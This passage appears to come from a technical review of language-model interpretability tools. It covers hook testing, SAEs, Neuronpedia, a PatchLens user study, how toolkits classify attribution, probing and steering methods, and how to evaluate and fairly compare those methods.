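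Two tools may even give the model different tokens for the same prompt. TransformerLens has usually added a special token at the start of each prompt, but version 2.9.0 stopped doing so by default for the BLOOM models. The extra token shifts every later token by one place, so "position 5" can refer to different words in two tools. Counting from the end of the prompt, as in the code above, avoids this mismatch.

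### Checking that a hook works

Tools now come with tests for some of these problems. Each time nnterp loads a model, it checks that

- each part returns an array of the expected shape,
- attention probabilities sum to one, if the user has switched them on,
- interventions change the output, and
- skipping layers preserves causality.

Dumas reports that these tests caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the day that version was released, but he describes them as sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs. TransformerLens 3.0 compares each adapter's output with the original Hugging Face model's. Neuronpedia compared interp-engine with Hugging Face's library and other interpretability tools on more than 50 models, and Lin reports that the comparison revealed several incorrect outputs in the other tools.

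Comparing final outputs is a strong test of a reimplementation, because an error almost anywhere will affect the logits. It's a weaker test of a wrapper, where the original code still computes the logits, so they can be correct even if a hook returns the wrong activation. Overwriting an activation with its own value has the same weakness, because the output stays the same wherever the hook is.

A better test of a hook's location is to check its activations against the model's structure. In GPT-2, the residual stream after a layer should equal the residual stream before it plus the outputs of attention and the MLP. If the activations at these four hook points don't satisfy this equation, apart from rounding, at least one hook isn't at the location it's named for.

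### SAELens and Neuronpedia

SAEs need extra software because researchers have to train them and then connect them to the model. SAELens is an open-source library for training and analysing them. It also includes SynthSAEBench, which Neuronpedia describes as a benchmark with 16,000 synthetic features. Researchers can use it to check whether an SAE recovers features they know are there.

A researcher can test an SAE feature by splicing the SAE into the model and intervening on the feature. A hook takes the activation, runs it through the SAE and passes the reconstruction to the later layers. TransformerLens added a class for this shortly before version 2.0, but the functionality has since moved to SAELens.

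The SAE's reconstruction error complicates such tests. In the earlier worked example, the activation $(2, 0.3)$ had the reconstruction $(1.5, 0)$, which came entirely from feature 1. Switching that feature off changes the reconstruction to $(0, 0)$. If the researcher runs the model with this reconstruction and compares the result with the original model's, the measured effect includes removing the error of $(0.5, 0.3)$ as well as the feature. Adding the error back in both runs fixes this. The activation is then $(2, 0.3)$ with the feature on and $(0.5, 0.3)$ with it off, so the two differ only by the feature's contribution of $(1.5, 0)$.

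Neuronpedia is a website that hosts trained SAEs. Anyone can look up a feature, read the passages that activate it and steer a model with it, without writing code. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) announced the release of the platform's code and 4 terabytes of data. Researchers can also query Neuronpedia from their own programs, including, according to its *Fall Update*, for SAE features on Llama 3.3 70B, a model few people could run at home. The site later added tools for several other methods, including the Assistant Axis, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens. Neuronpedia makes published results easy to inspect, but its automatic feature names can be as unreliable as those for the Qwen feature discussed earlier.

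### Can non-experts patch a model?

PatchLens is meant to let people run interventions without programming. It runs in a browser and sends the computation to NDIF. The user enters two prompts and sees a grid for each, with a row for every token and a column for every layer. Each cell shows the logit lens's top token. Dragging a cell from one grid to the other patches the activation.

In Lincroft and colleagues' example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct completes a sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". In a second sentence, about the Eiffel Tower, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third in the layer-20 cell at "Tower". When the user drags that cell onto the last token of "Colosseum", the answer changes to "Paris".

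The researchers tested PatchLens on 61 people recruited online who had no formal background in AI. They randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens with a guided tutorial and 29 to Transformer Explainer, an interactive website that shows how GPT-2's components fit together. Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
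|---|---|---|
| Mean correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Mean self-rated understanding, 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |

The difference in correct answers was −1.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.78 to 0.34. The study therefore can't show which tool taught more, but it makes a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely. One question used the term "weights", which Transformer Explainer introduces and the PatchLens tutorial doesn't. Leaving out that question reduced the gap to 0.91. The researchers gave no test beforehand, so they couldn't measure how much anyone had learned.

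PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than the other group did, although they answered fewer questions correctly. The difference in ratings was well within the margin of error. Still, making an intervention this easy could encourage people to read too much into one result. PatchLens patches one layer and one position for one pair of prompts. A researcher would repeat the test across many layers, positions and prompt pairs before claiming to have found where a model carries a fact.

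The clearest difference was in the prompts people wrote. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that the tutorial gave learners question forms they could reuse with their own content. One participant turned an example about a favourite colour into one about a favourite pet. But the PatchLens tutorial invited people to try their own prompts, and the tool shows nothing until they enter one, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of being able to intervene from the effect of the tutorial.

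The two groups had different kinds of trouble. In written comments, 35% of PatchLens users mentioned difficulty with the controls, compared with 10% of the other group. Only 10% of PatchLens users mentioned jargon and missing background knowledge, compared with 45% of the other group. PatchLens scored 59.1 on a standard usability scale, below the usual benchmark of 68, so patching was not easy even without programming.

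## How toolkits and surveys classify and compare the methods

Researchers who can read a model's activations still have to choose a method for analyzing them. Toolkits that implement these methods and surveys that review them group the methods differently, and each grouping obscures some of the differences between them.

### Explaining outputs by tokens or by concepts

The older toolkits explain an output by scoring parts of the input, which is called input attribution. Perturbation methods alter the input and measure how the output changes, while gradient methods compute how fast the output would change as the input changes. In an example from *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a classifier labels the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" as joyful, mainly because of the word "thrilled".

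Captum, a 2020 library, offers more than thirty attribution methods for PyTorch models. Inseq, from 2023, adapts methods from Captum to models that generate text, where every output token needs its own set of scores. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) describes Captum as the most widely used interpretability library for PyTorch, based on downloads and GitHub stars. But an attribution score doesn't show what the model computes from a token. Barez and colleagues add that different attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters and so can hardly explain what the model learned.

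Interpreto is an open-source library for Hugging Face language models, which its developers presented at the ACL conference in July 2026. It has ten attribution methods and a second family that it calls concept-based. A concept here is a recurring pattern in activations, and the library finds and uses concepts in four steps:

1. Split the model at a chosen layer and collect activations there from a dataset.
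2. Fit a concept model, such as PCA or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which turns each activation into a list of concept strengths.
3. Label each concept, usually by giving a language model the passages in which it is strongest.
4. Score how much each concept contributes to the output.

One way to do the last step is to multiply a concept's strength by the gradient of the output with respect to that strength. For example, a strength of 2 and a gradient of 0.5 give an estimated contribution of 1. This straight-line estimate has the same weaknesses as attribution patching.

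In one example, Poché and colleagues extracted 20 concepts from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, using 100 news articles. The first three steps took under three minutes on a consumer graphics card. The first ten labels included "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities", which, as they acknowledge, are hard to tell apart. They also point out that when a concept makes no sense, the fault could lie in the model, the concept model or the label, and that nobody has a good way to tell which.

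The split between tokens and concepts is useful for deciding what kind of explanation to show a user. But activation patching doesn't clearly fit either category, and Interpreto's developers don't plan to add circuit-level methods. The split also separates techniques that researchers often combine, as in the fourth step, which applies attribution to concepts.

Poupart built TDHook around such combinations. It works with any PyTorch model, including ones that play games or control robots, and has more than 25 methods that users can chain together. Poupart sorts methods by the data they use and what they produce, which gives three classes: attribution, latent manipulation and weights-based analysis. (The last examines the weights themselves, so that the explanation depends less on particular inputs.)

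One test replaced the gradient in attribution patching with scores from other attribution methods and compared the results with exact patching. Only methods closely related to the gradient worked. TDHook lets a user swap attribution methods in a line of code, but the methods don't necessarily measure the same thing. The latent manipulation class covers both probes, which only read activations, and steering, which changes them. Someone who relies on the class name could easily miss the difference between information that can be decoded and information that the model uses.

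### Sorting by purpose or by evidence

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, sort methods for engineers who want to change a model. They first list the objects a researcher can study, such as the residual stream, attention heads, neurons and SAE features. They then give six families of methods for locating the objects responsible for a behaviour and three for steering it:

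| Purpose | Family | What researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Locate | Magnitude analysis | Rank objects by size, such as the strength of a neuron's activation |
| Locate | Causal attribution | Patch or ablate objects and measure the output |
| Locate | Gradient detection | Rank objects by the output's sensitivity to them |
| Locate | Probing | Rank objects by how well a probe decodes a property from them |
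| Locate | Vocabulary projection | Turn objects into tokens, as the logit lens does |
| Locate | Circuit discovery | Find the connections that produce a behaviour |
| Steer | Amplitude manipulation | Scale, remove or replace an activation |
| Steer | Targeted optimisation | Retrain a small part of the weights |
| Steer | Vector arithmetic | Add a vector to activations or weights |

Ablation and patching appear twice, as causal attribution and as amplitude manipulation. Zhang and colleagues say the operation is identical and only the aim differs. The scheme therefore shows clearly what a method is for, but it groups methods that provide very different evidence. A neuron with large activations, a layer that a probe can read and a head whose removal breaks the behaviour all count as "located". Zhang and colleagues note, however, that researchers usually follow a probe with a causal test. None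 of the nine families is meant for verbalisers.

Locating a component before steering it also needs some care. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit, and Bajwa and Poesio detected high-stakes situations best at a later layer than the ones they used for steering. Zhang and colleagues concede that the field has no unified benchmark for localisation methods, so researchers often can't tell whether they have found the best component to change. Some check whether several methods agree, but agreement is less informative if the methods share an assumption, as two versions of attribution patching with different kinds of gradient would.

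Barez and colleagues sort methods by the evidence they provide. Behavioural methods examine outputs, input attribution identifies influential parts of the input, concept-based methods find or impose interpretable representations, and mechanistic methods analyse the computation. Under their definition, work counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it examines the model's internals and uses interventions to support causal claims.

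### Is probing mechanistic interpretability?

A probe meets the first of these criteria but not the second, so Barez and colleagues conclude that probing alone is not mechanistic interpretability. They consider it appropriate for showing that information is present, comparing layers, and suggesting hypotheses for causal tests. Probing becomes mechanistic when researchers also intervene on the direction the probe found.

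Other researchers use the term more widely. Zhang and colleagues include probing among its methods, Poché and colleagues call concept-based analysis of activations a component of it, and Barez and colleagues count Elman's 1991 study as part of the field's history. The wider use is defensible because probes examine a model's internals and supply many of the directions that researchers later test by intervention. Excluding probes would leave out the first half of a typical investigation.

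Their causal criterion, if applied strictly, would also exclude methods other than probes. Training an SAE involves no intervention on the model, and they describe the logit lens as correlational. Yet they give SAEs as an example of a mechanistic method and list verbalisers among the field's mainstream approaches. The criterion makes more sense for whole studies than for individual tools. A study that finds a direction with a probe, removes it and observes the predicted change would meet the criterion, whereas a probe that only screens requests for a chatbot would not need to.

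### One direction under several labels

A method's label can depend heavily on the classification scheme. For example, researchers can use the same difference-in-means vector, Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, to predict, cause or prevent refusals.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where the direction belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Poché and colleagues | Whether explanations use tokens or concepts | Supervised concepts, which Interpreto plans to add |
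| Poupart | Data used and results produced | Latent manipulation, for reading and steering alike |
| Zhang and colleagues | Object studied and action taken | Probing if it ranks layers, vector arithmetic if added |
| Barez and colleagues | Evidence provided | A probe if read, a steering vector and causal test if added |

The difference in means isn't an input attribution method, because it doesn't score tokens. Its label matters because researchers tend to compare a method with others of the same label. Researchers who think of it as a steering vector might not include it as a baseline for a new detector, although it had the highest detection score in AxBench. If they think of it as a probe instead, they might assume that it also works well for steering, where prompting scored nearly four times as high.

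### Five dimensions of evaluation

Barez and colleagues complain that researchers evaluate each kind of method by its own measures, often on selected examples and without simple baselines. SAE developers report reconstruction error, circuit researchers report how much behaviour a circuit recovers, and steering researchers report changes in output. To make results more comparable, they propose five dimensions:

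- **Attribution faithfulness:** do the scores that a method gives to components match the effects of intervening on them?
- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour do the identified components account for?
- **Stability:** does the finding survive a new random seed, slightly different settings or a paraphrased prompt?
- **Causal validity:** are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour?
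- **Human interpretability:** do people predict or repair the model's behaviour better with the explanation than without it?

Causal validity is the most detailed of these. Let $M$ be a measure of the behaviour and $S$ a set of components. Then

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{model with } S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{full model})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{only } S \text{ intact})}{M(\text{full model})}$$

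Wang and colleagues' results on GPT-2 small show how these scores work. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56 and their circuit's was 3.10, so the circuit's sufficiency is 3.10/3.56, or 0.87. Removing all the name-mover heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over, so their necessity is 0.05.

Specificity is the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed sizes of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. The score depends on how many controls the researchers choose. If an intervention has an effect of 2 on the target and 0.5 on each control, its specificity is 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67, with two controls and 2/(2 + 4), or 0.33, with eight. Researchers can therefore compare specificity scores only if they used the same controls.

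Barez and colleagues recommend reporting all five dimensions, including unfavourable results, but they don't say how to weigh one against another. They acknowledge that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies and that any threshold for success is somewhat arbitrary. The framework also suits explanations better than detectors, because its dimensions leave out false alarms on rare events and compute use, which matter most for a probe that monitors live traffic.

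### What toolkit comparisons measure

Toolkit papers usually include a table that compares the new library with its rivals. Poupart says he selected the features in the TDHook table "to highlight the tdhook library's strengths". TDHook has every capability listed, including support for TensorDict, the data structure on which it is built. The table lists more than 35 ready-made methods for Captum, more than 25 for TDHook, and none for NNsight, pyvene and TransformerLens. Yet researchers can patch an activation in a few lines of code with any of those last three, and Interpreto uses NNsight to split models and collect activations.

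Poché and colleagues' main table has a column for each step of their own pipeline, and only Interpreto has a tick in every column. NNsight, nnterp and TransformerLens share a row with a single tick, for splitting the model. That row is accurate, but most of what researchers do with these three libraries is not a step in the pipeline.

Such tables can help someone choose software, but not choose between a probe and an SAE, because they contain no measurements of how well the methods work. Accuracy depends mostly on the method, since two correct implementations with the same settings should give the same scores. But settings differ between libraries. By default, Interpreto multiplies each gradient by the input and combines tokens into words, so its scores may not match those from another library's method of the same name.

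Poupart compared TDHook with rival libraries on time, memory and disk space. He reproduced the introductory example from each library's documentation in TDHook, checked that the results agreed and ran over a hundred variations. Using these examples is fairer than choosing tasks that suit TDHook. He couldn't reproduce TransformerLens's caching exactly, because that library modifies the model. TDHook ran up to twice as fast as Captum on integrated gradients with several outputs, but Captum used memory more efficiently. Poupart recommends Captum to anyone who mainly needs a large catalogue of attribution methods.

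*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes Neuronpedia's Interpretability Explorer as a crowdsourced map of tools, papers and replications, grouped by topic. The Explorer opened as a public beta in April 2026 and doesn't rank methods. Anyone can submit an entry, including a blog post or a video, so an entry's presence is not evidence that a method works. The replications may prove more useful for comparing methods. Neuronpedia plans to include results from a community project that helps people use AI coding agents to repeat published experiments on several open models.

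### What a fair comparison needs

If one study reports an AUROC of 0.95 for a probe and another reports 0.90 for an SAE feature, the difference may not come from the methods. To find out, researchers need to run both methods on the same model and cached activations, with the same training, validation and test examples. They should choose layers and other settings using only the validation examples, and tune each method about the same amount.

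Testing methods on the same examples also makes small differences between them easier to detect. Suppose method A classifies 900 of 1,000 examples correctly and method B 890. On two separate test sets, the standard error of that difference would be about 14 examples, so a lead of 10 would be weak evidence that A is better. On a shared test set, only the examples on which the methods disagree affect the difference. If A alone is right on 20 and B alone on 10, the standard error is about $\sqrt{20 + 10} \approx 5.5$. The lead is then nearly two standard errors, which is much stronger evidence, though still not conclusive.

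Comparing methods on identical activations isn't always appropriate because some methods, such as a verbaliser, may work only at the layer they were trained on. In such cases, each method can use the layer where it performs best on the validation data, as long as the researchers report which layers they chose.

The baselines should also be the same for every method. Barez and colleagues suggest random directions, principal components, individual neurons and, where labels exist, supervised probes. An untrained copy of the model and a predictor given only the text are also worth adding, since each has accounted for a result that had seemed impressive. For steering, the obvious baseline is a prompt that asks for the behaviour. AxBench, MIB and SAEBench meet many of these conditions, but each covers only some of the methods.

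### The methods side by side

The claims in this table assume that the method has passed the relevant controls.

| Method | Input needed | Output | Claim supported | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Gradients or altered inputs | A score for each token | The output is sensitive to these tokens | Methods disagree |
| Probe | Labelled activations | A class or number | The property is decodable | Detects a correlate |
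| Lens | Activations and the unembedding matrix; some also need unlabelled text | Ranked tokens | These words are decodable | Misses longer concepts or shows the answer too early |
| Verbaliser | Activations and a language model, usually fine-tuned | Sentences | The described information is decodable | Invents details or reconstructs the text |
| SAE | Many unlabelled activations | A dictionary of features | These patterns recur | Features change with the seed and dictionary size |
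| Activation patching | Pairs of matched prompts | A change in output | The output depends on what differs between the activations | Backup components hide the effect |
| Ablation or erasure | Replacement values, or labels for erasure | A loss of behaviour | The model uses what was removed | Removes other information too |
| Distributed alignment search | A proposed algorithm and pairs of inputs | A set of directions | Swapping them changes the output as the algorithm predicts | Finds a pathway the model doesn't normally use |
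| Steering | A direction and a strength | Changed text or scores | Adding the direction can change the behaviour | Side effects, or the opposite effect on some inputs |
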